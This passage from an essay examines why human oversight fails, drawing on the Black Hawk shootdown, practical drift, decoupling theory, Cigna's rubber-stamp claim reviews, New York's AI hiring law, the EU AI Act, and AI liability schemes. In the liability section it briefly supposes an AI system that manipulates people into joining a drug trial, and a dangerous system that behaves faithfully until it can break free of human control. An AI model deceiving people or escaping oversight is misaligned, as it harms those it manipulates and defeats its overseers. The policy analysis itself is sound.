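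Relatives of the dead were not satisfied with the inquiry, and Congress asked the General Accounting Office, its investigative agency, to review it. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) concluded that the Board had gathered evidence thoroughly, but found three faults in its report. For example, the report left out the pilots' duty to report to the officer on the AWACS. It also repeated a former commander's claim that this officer had no power to make decisions, although better-placed witnesses had contradicted it.

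The third fault concerned the codes. The Board's president had concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I reply because the Black Hawks were using the wrong Mode I code. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, at least some of their attempts should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. Nobody could establish why none did. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first check of Mode IV, a more secure signal, had come back friendly. Nine days later he testified that the friendly reply had lasted only a second, and attributed it to a fault in the system.

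This finding complicates the drift view. The Black Hawk crews' habit of leaving the wrong code on is a clear example of drift from procedure, but it may not have affected whether they survived.

GAO also looked into the discipline of the F-15 pilots, which the Board's report had not discussed. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft that was outside the no-fly zone. The officer then serving as Airborne Command Element had to tell them several times to stop before they obeyed. That evening several F-15 pilots came to him and questioned whether he was a "combat player". In response, the operation's director of flying told the F-15s' representative that the officer's word was final and that the pilots must follow the written rules.

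The military investigated 14 officers over the shootdown and took some action against 11 of them. Most received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. The wingman faced charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but the Air Force dropped them after a hearing. It court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the AWACS controllers. He was acquitted of dereliction of duty in June 1995. That August, six days after a congressional hearing on the accident, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified both pilots from flying for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

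### Snook's theory of practical drift

Snook concluded that nearly everyone involved had behaved as organisational research would lead one to expect. He called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". The sociologist Charles Perrow had used "normal accident" to mean an accident that is bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake.

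The theory depends on *coupling*, Snook's term for how closely the parts of an organisation depend on one another at a given moment. When coupling is tight, what one unit does immediately affects the others, whereas loosely coupled units can get on with their own work. Snook also distinguished between people who act according to the rules and those who act according to the task in front of them. Combining the two distinctions gives four stages, which *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) summarises for safety managers.

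| Stage | How closely units depend on one another | What people go by | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Closely | The rules | Yes |
| Engineered | Loosely | The rules | No |
| Applied | Loosely | The task | Yes |
| Failed | Closely | The task | No |

In the first stage, planners write rules for an operation whose parts all depend on one another. They plan for the worst case, partly because it is the one that matters and partly because nobody wants to be blamed for leaving something out, so the rules they write suit an emergency.

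In the second stage, the operation is under way and most days are not emergencies. People still follow the rules, even when they require coordination that the day's work doesn't need. A controller hands over a helicopter at the border and takes it back a few minutes later, and the handover makes nothing safer. Snook regarded this stage as unstable because people keep meeting rules that don't fit their work.

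Practical drift is the move to the third stage. Each unit adjusts its habits to suit its own job, newcomers learn those habits from colleagues rather than from the manual, and every day without trouble makes the written rule look less necessary. The third stage can last for years because the new habits work better under ordinary conditions. Diane Vaughan's *normalisation of deviance* is a similar idea, but it concerns how people come to accept a departure from the rules that they know about, while drift can happen without anyone noticing.

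The fourth stage begins when something unusual makes the units depend on one another again. Each now needs the others to follow the rules, and none of them does. Snook observes that people in the third stage still assume everyone else is following the original rules, even though they know they aren't doing so themselves. The F-15 pilots assumed that the AWACS crew would tell them about any friendly helicopters. The helicopter crews assumed that the AWACS crew was tracking their flight. The officer on the AWACS assumed that the pilots would ask him before firing.

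This also explains why having many safeguards gave less protection than it seemed to. Suppose there are five, and each fails on one flight in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all five will fail together about once in 100,000 flights. But suppose one flight in 50 goes deep into the zone, and each safeguard fails half the time on those flights and slightly less than one time in ten on the rest. Each still fails on one flight in ten overall, but all five now fail together about once in 1,600 flights. These figures are invented, but the exception to the search rule and the missing handover did both rest on the assumption that the helicopters would stay near the border, which was false for a trip to Irbil.

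The hospital whose pharmacists approve an AI system's orders could go through the same stages. While the pharmacists shorten their check, the doctors may stop reading the orders closely because a pharmacist checks them, and the vendor may treat the pharmacists' approvals as evidence that its system is safe. Each group would be relying on a full check that nobody does any more, and none would find out until the system got a dose badly wrong.

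After an accident, managers tend to write more rules, which begins the cycle again. Snook warned, in a passage that Leemann quotes, that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift". The military's response to the shootdown gives some reason to worry. One team that assessed the operation in 1994 made more than 40 recommendations, and another in 1995 made 166 more. But the Army also made some changes that did not depend on anyone's habits, putting compatible radios in the Black Hawks and painting white stripes on their rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them from above.

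The shootdown illustrates drift well but is a poor test of the theory, because Snook built the theory from it. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, found almost no direct empirical research on drift and noted that everything known about it came from looking back at accidents. Investigators of a disaster will nearly always find rules that people had stopped following. They would probably also find some in units that never had an accident, but nobody knows how many. The theory does not predict how fast drift happens, or which departures from the rules will turn out to be dangerous and which are improvements.

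### Drift as a failure of control

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues accept that practice moved away from procedure, but they put more emphasis on the organisation's failure to enforce the limits that keep it safe, which they see as the cause of accidents. They start with the relevant limit, that nobody may fire at a friendly aircraft, and work upwards from the equipment to the pilots, the AWACS crew, the Army and Air Force commanders and finally the headquarters in Europe. At each level they ask what the people in charge were supposed to control, what they believed was happening, and what information came back to them.

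Faults near the top of the chain of command are easy to miss if one concentrates on the people most directly involved in the shootdown. The operation's mission and structure changed in September 1991, but its written plan did not. The reorganisation abolished the job of keeping the Army and the Air Force informed about each other's flights, and nobody took over the work. By the time of the shootdown, the helicopter detachment had not sent anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

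Leveson and colleagues also disagree with Snook about why the first controller did not hand over the helicopters to the second. Snook partly blamed a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues point out that the first controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. If they are right, bad luck that morning played a smaller part in this failure than Snook's account suggests. They also doubt that anyone can know why the pilots fired so quickly. The pilots' explanations changed between the day of the shootdown and the official inquiry, by which time they faced possible charges of negligent homicide.

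The bigger difference is that Snook makes the drift sound close to inevitable, given rules written for emergencies and a long run of quiet days, whereas Leveson and colleagues think a commander can catch it by regularly checking what people are doing. Nobody in Operation Provide Comfort had set up formal audits to do this, so the commanders did not know how far practice had moved from the rules. Leveson and colleagues' account seems more useful for anyone deciding how to oversee an AI system, because it points to something they can measure. For example, the hospital could put a few deliberately wrong orders in the pharmacists' queue each month and count how many they catch.

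Defenders of the incentive view could also draw on this account, because sound incentives give leaders a reason to pay for audits, at least when they suspect that something is wrong.

### What incentives explain

Whether incentives explain an accident depends on who stood to gain from taking the risk and who would have borne the loss. Nobody gained from the 26 deaths in the shootdown, which seems to count against the incentive view, but an oil company does not gain from a refinery fire either.

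By that test, the F-15 pilots are the best evidence for the incentive view. Shooting down an enemy aircraft is a rare distinction for a fighter pilot in peacetime. F-16 pilots had by then scored the operation's only fighter kill and all of those in Bosnia. Officials told GAO that the rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become unusually intense. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force's commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, thought this partly explained the pilots' haste. He said the delay from involving their superiors would have ruined their chance of a kill.

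There was no military reason to hurry. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone, and the mission director said they were so slow that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them before they left the no-fly zone. One expert remarked that even a real Hind would threaten an F-15 only if the fighter were more or less parked in front of it. Owskey's subtitle attributes the shootdown to "undisciplined aggressiveness".

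Drift explains this part of the story badly, because pilots who resent a safeguard that denies them kills notice when they stop following it. If they had simply fallen out of the habit of reporting to the officer on the AWACS, the row a week earlier should have reminded them. Officials told GAO that the row was well known throughout the fighter community, although GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who was also the squadron's commander, had been at the meeting where the director of flying restated the rule.

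The incentive reading also fits a difference between two fighter squadrons. F-16s sometimes flew low enough to run into helicopters, and the head of one F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain the Black Hawks' schedules. F-15s did not fly such missions, and the head of their squadron had not asked for the schedules. Both squadrons belonged to the same organisation and had the same flight order, but the F-16 squadron had more reason to care where the helicopters were. This closely matches what the incentive view would lead us to expect, though it is only one comparison, and the F-15s' commander may simply never have thought to ask.

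People also had little to gain from coordinating with other units. Pilkington asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff, because he thought the F-15s needed closer supervision. The general who could have supplied one replied that he had none to spare. He would have lost a pilot, while most of the benefit would have gone to another operation. According to a book by the mother of one of the dead officers, which Leveson and colleagues cite, Black Hawk pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them. They urgently wanted to be able to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the accident. The instructors resting on the AWACS presumably didn't expect anyone to check on them.

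Yet eagerness for a kill explains only the last few minutes. The pilots were eager to shoot down an *Iraqi* helicopter, and they thought they had found one because everything they had been told that morning implied that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. A pilot who believed there was even a one-in-twenty chance that the helicopter was American would surely have made a second pass, whatever the F-16s were about to do. The wingman told GAO that, in hindsight, they should have made one, but that he had been "comfortable with the decision" at the time. Competition made the pilots quick to act on a false belief, but that belief came largely from changes in the flight order, the search rule and the AWACS crew's habits, and nobody had made those changes to gain from the risk.

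GAO thought it difficult to predict whether the helicopters would have been saved if the pilots had obeyed the rule and called the officer on the AWACS. He had not realised that the aircraft were Black Hawks either.

The incentive view has a harder time explaining the behaviour of the people with the most to lose. The Black Hawk crews' lives depended on these safeguards, and changing their identification code would have taken a few seconds. They left it alone because they did not know they were supposed to change it. The change might not have saved them, but they had every reason to want it made. They did ask for help with the radios, a danger they knew about. Their incentives led them to act only on the risks they could see.

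Pilkington commanded the operation, flew F-16s and was a regular passenger on the Black Hawks, so a mistake by his own fighters could have killed him. A harsher penalty for failure would hardly have given him a stronger reason to want the safeguards to work, but what he saw as a pilot and passenger led him to believe that they did. On the Black Hawks, he got the impression that the AWACS was tracking the helicopters properly. At the F-16 pilots' briefings, he saw the helicopters' schedules and assumed that every squadron received them. He did not know that the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them.

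## The view that oversight rules and daily practice come apart

In Snook's account, people start out following a rule and slowly move away from it. But a rule can also have little effect from the start. Organisational scholars use the term *decoupling* for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does, or between what it does and the goal the rules serve. If such gaps are common, a law that requires a human to approve an AI system's decisions may lead people to approve a great many of them with very little checking.

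### Rules adopted for outsiders

The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and policies because outsiders expect them to. The usual explanation was that this formal structure coordinates the work, but researchers kept finding that staff paid it little attention from day to day. Courts, funders and the public share ideas about how a responsible organisation runs. A hospital with the expected committees and review procedures attracts money and staff, and can answer a charge of negligence more easily, whether or not the procedures do any good.

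Because rules are general, a procedure that outsiders expect a hospital to follow may make little sense for a particular patient. If the hospital abandons the procedure, it loses their confidence, but if it follows the procedure to the letter, the work suffers. It could admit that the procedure doesn't fit, or promise to reform it, but either would concede that the present arrangements are no good. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually keep the procedure on paper and let their staff work as they judge best. Managers leave the work to professionals whom they don't watch closely, state their goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan wrote. Inspections become ceremonies, because a serious inspection would document the gap between the procedure and what staff do.

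Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and it would be rude to check. Meyer and Rowan called this a "logic of confidence and good faith", and thought it might be the most reasonable way to get people to do good work when the official rules don't suit it. The crews over northern Iraq trusted one another in much the same way. But in Snook's theory the gap between rules and practice opens by accident and nobody needs it, whereas in Meyer and Rowan's it lasts because it is useful to the organisation.

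Meyer and Rowan expected the gap to be widest where outsiders can't easily judge results. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a student badly. Critical tasks are hard to place on this scale because their failures can be obvious but rare. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a check that guards against one disaster in fifty years gives outsiders no result to judge in an ordinary year. The hospital's managers see a log full of approvals and no overdoses, whether or not the pharmacists are checking carefully.

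Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory, with examples drawn mostly from schools, hospitals and public agencies. Their paper does not test the theory or show how often a rule fails in this way. In Utah, for instance, the doctors who had to review Doctronic's renewals do seem to have read them.

### A reviewer who does not read and a reviewer who cannot see

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, people don't follow the rule. In *means–ends decoupling*, they follow it, but this doesn't achieve the rule's purpose.

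Suppose the hospital's AI system copies a new patient's weight from a referral letter into the chart and drafts an order for a blood thinner at 1 mg per kilogram. The patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kg), but the system misreads the unit and enters 154 kg. It then drafts the order for 154 mg, more than twice the right dose.

The hospital's policy requires pharmacists to check the dose against the chart. One pharmacist approves the order from the summary line in five seconds without opening the chart, which is an example of policy–practice decoupling. Her colleague follows the policy, but it fails to protect the patient, which is an example of means–ends decoupling. He spends the full two minutes, opens the chart, multiplies the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram, and gets the dose the system ordered. The patient still gets an overdose because the figure he checked against came from the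 system he was checking.

The two approvals look the same in the log, but a manager who discovered the problem would need a different fix for each. More time or a stern memo might get the first pharmacist to read the chart. Neither would help her colleague, who needs a source for the weight that doesn't depend on the AI system.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more important of the two. Organisations face growing pressure to be transparent and accountable, so they have more reason to follow their policies, even when nobody knows whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to grow more complicated, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their main goals. The hospital might respond to an overdose by requiring a second pharmacist's signature, then a training course, then a quarterly report on completion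 of the course. Staff would do all of this work, but none of it would catch the wrong weight.

If they are right, a regulator who forces people to follow an oversight rule may only replace one kind of decoupling with the other. But their paper reviews other people's research, and "more common" is their judgement, not based on a count of cases.

### What oversight policies ask of people

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world to study what governments expect of the people who oversee their algorithms (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2021). Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score risk for either criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect and abuse.

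He sorted the documents by how much they demanded.

| What the policy does | Number of documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Any token human involvement gets round it |
| Stresses that a human has discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People are poor judges of when to overrule |
| Requires human involvement to be "meaningful" | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients don't work well |

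The best-known restriction on "solely" automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Read literally, it stops applying once a person signs off on the result. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to have someone rubber-stamp decisions. European and British data protection authorities noticed the same loophole, and they now say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count.

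Policies in the other two groups assume that a person who can overrule the algorithm will do so at the right moments. Green found little evidence of this. When police in London reviewed possible matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often do depart from risk scores, but mainly to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. (Whether a particular override is a mistake is harder to say, since judges are supposed to weigh things that the scores leave out.)

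Guidance on "meaningful" oversight tends to recommend that people have the authority to overrule the system, understand how it works, and be independent enough not to rely on it. Judges already have the authority to overrule. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training people to verify an automated system's output reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He also found contrary evidence from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the algorithm's errors.

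Green's second complaint is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies persuasively that if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, judges' discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about its accuracy.

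Human review also lets others blame the reviewer when a system makes a mistake. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that made the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system, used alone, would be wrong about 96% of the time. The police force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible.

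His 41 documents are not a representative sample. He found them through legislation searches, academic articles and news stories, and chose two of the tools because they were controversial. The count covers only the text of the policies. The evidence that they fail comes from separate studies, few of which observed officials working under those policies. So his article is good evidence that lawmakers required human oversight without checking that it works, but weaker evidence of how often oversight fails.

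### 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest large-scale example of policy–practice decoupling comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, obtained internal company documents and interviewed former employees about a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm checks whether the patient's diagnosis is among the conditions for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors to be rejected.

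According to the documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reviews of two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Another former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

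Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not answer further questions about this. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they can lead it to deny payment but not care. A former executive replied that Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna health plans later sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had broken state rules requiring a thorough and fair review.

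PXDX is a simple matching list, more than a decade old, that would hardly count as AI today. The task was not critical, since a typical claim was for a few hundred dollars. The case matters because the law required a human in the loop, and a human signed every letter.

Cigna's practice also looks deliberate rather than the result of drift, since nobody there began by reading files and gradually stopped. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that designed the system, said that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. Some executives wondered whether such fast rejections were legal, and the company's lawyers said they were. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

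### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers who use such software must pay for an independent audit each year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't require human review, but it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, the law could cover only one, depending on how each describes its hiring.

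*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 published audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily ignore the law, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" to warn against assuming that they did. Such an employer might be breaking the law, but it might also use no AI hiring tools or have decided that its tools aren't covered, and an outsider can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and one said that it had stopped using such tools for jobs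 in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. The law changed these employers' daily practice in a way that can't be detected by counting published audits.

The audits that were published had suspiciously good results. American regulators tend to look more closely at a hiring process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with poor results before the students began their search.

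In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller also concluded that enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the state's auditors rang the city's helpline posing as people with complaints, and most of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found very little wrong, but the auditors identified 17 potential violations.

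The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. These refusals fit Meyer and Rowan's account, since either step might have produced evidence that the law wasn't working.

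Hiring isn't a critical task either, but the New York case shows how organisations respond to a rule about algorithms when they can decide for themselves whether it covers them. A hospital under such a rule would have the same choice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most ambitious oversight requirement so far, and it does cover critical tasks. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to do this must be in a position to:

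- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum where requiring two people would be disproportionate.

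These oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the law came into force on 27 July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

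Article 14 is better drafted than most of the policies Green studied, because it names automation bias and requires oversight to be effective. But its effect depends largely on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials that measure whether overseers improve the outcome. A hospital could pass a checklist by warning its pharmacists about automation bias, whereas a trial would measure whether they caught the wrong weight.

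*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts too much of the burden of addressing automation bias on the companies that supply AI systems, and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many orders each pharmacist has to get through in an hour.

### When the gap is an incentive problem

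A defender of the incentive view can argue that much of this record supports it, starting with Cigna. Rejecting a claim the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. PXDX removed that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to about 17,800 more rejections a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX rejection. The company kept the savings, patients paid for the mistakes, and the doctor's signature satisfied the rule. If Cigna had had to compensate every patient it wrongly refused, it would have had a much stronger incentive to read the files.

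The New York employers who withheld their audits also seem to have responded to incentives. The city's maximum fine was thought to be about $547,500 a year per employer, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and publishing a bad audit would give plaintiffs evidence. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may have advised clients that breaking the disclosure law was safer. Heavy penalties for discrimination worked against the rule meant to reveal it, so simply raising penalties would not necessarily have helped.

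An oversight rule can even make incentives worse. The hospital that would bear a full $50 million loss keeps its pharmacists' check, which costs $500,000 a year but prevents an average of $1 million in losses. Suppose it could instead pay one person $100,000 a year to approve every order unread, and a court would treat this as reasonable care and make the hospital pay only a quarter of the damage. The hospital would save $400,000 a year and expect to pay $250,000 more in damages, so it would drop the real check. Meyer and Rowan noted that accepted procedures help protect against claims of negligence, and in Detroit the human reviewers took the blame for a system that others had chosen. Where a signature gives this kind of protection, the incentive view explains the gap well, and the remedy is to stop accepting the signature as proof of care.

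The city department is harder to classify. It made no money from weak enforcement. Its officials don't suffer when an employer discriminates, but the same is true at nearly every regulator, including the good ones. A lack of staff and a habit of waiting for complaints seem enough to explain the weak enforcement.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, give some reason to doubt that incentives explain every gap between policy and practice. They studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical outside pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some of these departures were intentional, and others were unplanned. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies facing the same public pressure can still pay their managers for different things.

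The incentive view is least useful when people follow the rule in good faith and it still fails. The London police may be an example. They were reviewing the matches, and nothing in Green's account suggests that they gained by getting them wrong, although a wrongful stop harms the person stopped more than the officer. The pharmacist who spent two minutes checking a dose against the wrong weight is certainly an example, because he would have done the same multiplication even if he had been personally liable for the overdose.

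Failures of this kind can also cause premature delegation. Suppose the hospital has not yet adopted the AI system, would bear the full loss from any disaster, and expects to save $500,000 a year after paying pharmacists to check every order. Without a check, the chance of a disaster is 2% a year. The managers assume that the pharmacists will catch nine in ten dangerous errors, reducing the expected cost of a disaster to $100,000 a year, so they adopt the system. If most of the dangerous errors are like the wrong weight and the pharmacists catch only one in ten, the expected cost is $900,000 a year, which exceeds the savings. The hospital has then delegated a critical task too early, even though its incentives are sound and everyone performs the check as written.

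A defender can answer, as with the oil company, that sound incentives give the managers a reason to find out the true figure. But hardly any of the 41 policies Green read cited evidence that human oversight works, and a manager with signed approvals proving that a legal requirement for human review was met may think there is nothing left to find out.

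## Whether AI companies can be given sound incentives

Defenders of the incentive view can say that the incentives were never sound in the cases of Cigna, Cruise and many others. That reply only helps a regulator if someone can make the incentives sound. For a hospital or an oil company, this mostly means making it pay for the damage it does. This is harder with an AI company, because it might do more damage than it could ever pay for.

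### The judgment-proof problem

A company is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Suppose an AI company is worth $800 billion and one of its systems causes a loss of $5 trillion. Even if the company pays everything it has, it covers only 16% of the loss, and other people bear the remaining $4.2 trillion. Losses this large are plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

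Suppose the company's system updates the software that runs electricity grids. Engineers check each change, which costs $2 billion a year, and dropping the check would add a 0.1% yearly chance of the $5 trillion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the check is worth keeping. But the company can lose only the $800 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $800 million a year, and it drops the check. It would have a reason to keep the check only if it were worth more than $2 trillion.

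Even 16% is an upper limit, because the company may win in court or settle for less. Once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, any further damage also costs it nothing. A failure that did $10 trillion of damage would cost it the same $800 billion, so it gains nothing by paying to prevent the extra damage.

The problem arises only when the loss is very large or the company is very small. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which this company could pay. It could certainly pay for a refinery fire or a series of overdoses, so for most critical tasks a court could in principle make it bear the whole loss. But if a start-up worth $10 million had sold the hospital its AI system, it could pay only a fifth of a $50 million loss.

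### Damages for disasters that did not happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes two changes to American law in *Your AI Breaks It?*. One is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm its AI systems cause, however careful it was. The owner of a pet tiger is already strictly liable if it bites a neighbour. Someone harmed by an AI system, however, usually has to prove negligence, and Weil thinks a company that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. A court would ask whether the company had skipped a usual precaution, but would be unlikely to ask whether it should have released the system at all.

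Under strict liability, the hospital also could not protect itself by paying someone to approve every order without reading it, because the court would not consider how much care the hospital had taken.

Weil's other proposal deals with losses too large for a company to pay. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would charge the company for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm the system did. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that it released a system that deceives people to finish a job.

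The size of the penalty depends on how often such near misses happen. If there are 1,000 for every $5 trillion catastrophe, a penalty of $5 billion each time would make the company bear the full expected loss. If there are only ten, each penalty would have to be $500 billion, more than half of what the company is worth, for an incident that may have killed nobody. Weil accepts that the method works badly when near misses are rare. They may well be rarest with the most dangerous systems, since such a system could, as Weil also describes, serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control.

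The oil company's managers grew confident because nothing had gone wrong in 100 restarts. Unlike ordinary liability, a $5 billion penalty for a near miss would shake that kind of confidence before a disaster did. But it would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, much as some New York employers withheld their audits. Courts would have to estimate the chance and cost of a catastrophe that never happened, and Weil calls for research into how they could do it. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law first.

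### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever the company responsible for a disaster could not pay. Suppose there are five, each worth $800 billion. Together they could pay $4 trillion, or 80% of a $5 trillion loss, so the victims would recover much more. The company that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $800 billion, so its incentive to prevent one would be no stronger than before. But its mistakes could now ruin its four rivals, so they would have a reason to inspect its work.

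This might restrain the boldest adopters. Of the 40 oil companies imagined earlier, the 35 careful ones could do nothing while the other five saved money. If the 35 had to pay for the other five's fires, they would try to prevent them. Friedman expects AI companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that make AI systems safer.

Rivals probably could not find out enough about one another, since they would have to share closely guarded work. Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. But those figures reflect a company's size more than how well it checks its systems, so a company that hired more engineers to check them would owe about as much as before. Friedman concedes that the scheme is "not a panacea" and would do little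 if courts rarely found AI companies liable.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could also require AI companies to insure against the harm they might do. This would address overconfidence, because the insurer would make its own estimate of the risk and lose money if it were wrong. Suppose the oil company's managers put the chance of a fire at 0.3% but their insurer puts it at 1%. To cover a $500 million fire, the insurer will charge about $5 million for each restart without engineers. Skipping the engineers' check saves only $2 million, so the managers will keep it even if they think the insurer's estimate is too high.

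There is some precedent for insurers improving security practices. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires more proof of identity than a password, standard in the industry.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, judge the same history much more harshly. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but most insurers set their prices by a company's revenue and industry, so companies saved little by improving their security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires rather than testing their clients' systems. In 2019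 and 2020 they were surprised by a surge of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment.

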